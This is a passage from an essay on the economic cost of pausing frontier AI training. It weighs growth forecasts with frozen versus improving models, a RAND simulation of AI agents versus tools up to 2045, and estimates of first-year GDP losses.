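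The essay confidently predicted that this would not happen by 2030, with or without a pause, at least if it meant robots fully taking over a tenth of the physical tasks people do now. Many pause proposals would also limit the supply of chips, which robots need for training, especially in simulations. The essay conceded that robotics depends more on data than on computing power and would slow less than language models.

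Neither side offers much evidence. The essay relies on growth models, which do not show how much of the extra growth today's AI could produce. The commenter makes a judgement about engineering without citing any trial or data on robots. Even the growth predicted with frozen AI is higher than the 3.3 percent that the median economist expected before 2030 under rapid progress.

The electricity comparison also fits a ban on AI better than a pause on frontier training. A closer equivalent of the reference pause would have stopped engineers for a year from building generators more powerful than the best of 1880, while factories and cities went on installing existing models. Such a rule would have cost little in 1881 but a great deal if it had lasted until 1920, and the essay's argument is strongest against a halt of that length.

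For the reference pause, the argument about chips favours the commenter. A halt on training would leave more chips for robotics, and the investor's model also assumes this. But Slotkin's proposal could well slow robotics down, because it would stop new data centres.

Some people who want to slow AI down still expect very fast growth. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In their introduction to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". But the plan lets AI keep improving slowly for years, so it offers little evidence of how fast the economy would grow if models were frozen at one level.

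*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, is a better source on this question. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. This supports the view that very fast growth requires AI to do far more than it does now. However, the scenarios also differ in how disruptive AI is, and existing models might be able to do some of the additional work if people used them better.

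The dispute affects the cost of a pause less than it seems to. Suppose the economy would grow by 10 percent a year with improving AI, which the commenter thinks is close to inevitable, and by 2 percent with no AI at all. If it would grow by 5 percent with frozen models, better models account for five of the eight extra points, so s is about 0.6. A one-year pause would then cost $1.5 trillion in the first year and leave output 4.5 percent lower until AI caught up. If frozen models added nothing, s would be 1, and the pause would cost $2.4 trillion and leave output 7.3 percent lower. Whether the economy would grow by 10 percent matters more, since the first-year loss was only $390 billion under the economists' median forecasts.

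### Twenty years without autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, is the closest thing to another published estimate, though it estimates the cost of a much longer restriction. It compares two versions of the American economy up to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that helps people work. In the other, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can make as many copies as their computers can run.

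In 1,000 simulations, the economy with agents grew by 5.8 percent a year on average and the economy with tools by 2.0 percent. A few extreme results raised the average for agents, and the median was 4.6 percent. In 2 percent of the simulations, the economy with tools grew faster. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large on average.

Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the other benefits, such as safety, equaled 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how people feel about risk. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $36 trillion to $84 trillion. The yearly gaps between the two average growth paths add up to about 13 times today's GDP, so the result depends a lot on how heavily the model discounts risky and distant income.

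The most important input is how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold and labels it highly speculative. The simulations also assume that people have already made such agents safe, so the $36 trillion to $84 trillion is the cost of going without safe agents and does not apply to a pause meant to find out how to make them safe.

The economy with tools also doesn't match the reference pause, because today's models already work as agents. If a pause did lower growth for one year from the average rate with agents to the rate with tools, it would cost about $1.1 trillion in the first year and leave output 3.6 percent lower afterwards. With the median rate instead of the average, it would cost $780 billion and leave output 2.5 percent lower. In most of the simulations, however, the two economies take 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly,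 so a halt in 2027 would cost much less at first.

### The tests

The investor's model and Gan's both estimate the value of better AI models, not just of access to AI, but neither covers the whole economy. Neither provides evidence of cause and effect, because almost every important number in them is a judgement. They differ most on whether AI can catch up after a pause. The investor assumes that later regulation puts AI further behind every year, while Gan assumes that the company can use its larger supply of computing power to recover.

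Gan's treatment fits the reference pause better, and it gives a loss of about 1.9 to 2.4 percent of five years of AI services. If those services averaged 5 percent of GDP, the loss would be $140 billion to $180 billion. The loss is proportional to the value of the services, so at 20 percent of GDP it would be about $560 billion to $730 billion. We can't convert the investor's revenue figures into a comparable GDP loss because the model doesn't estimate how much of that revenue is new output.
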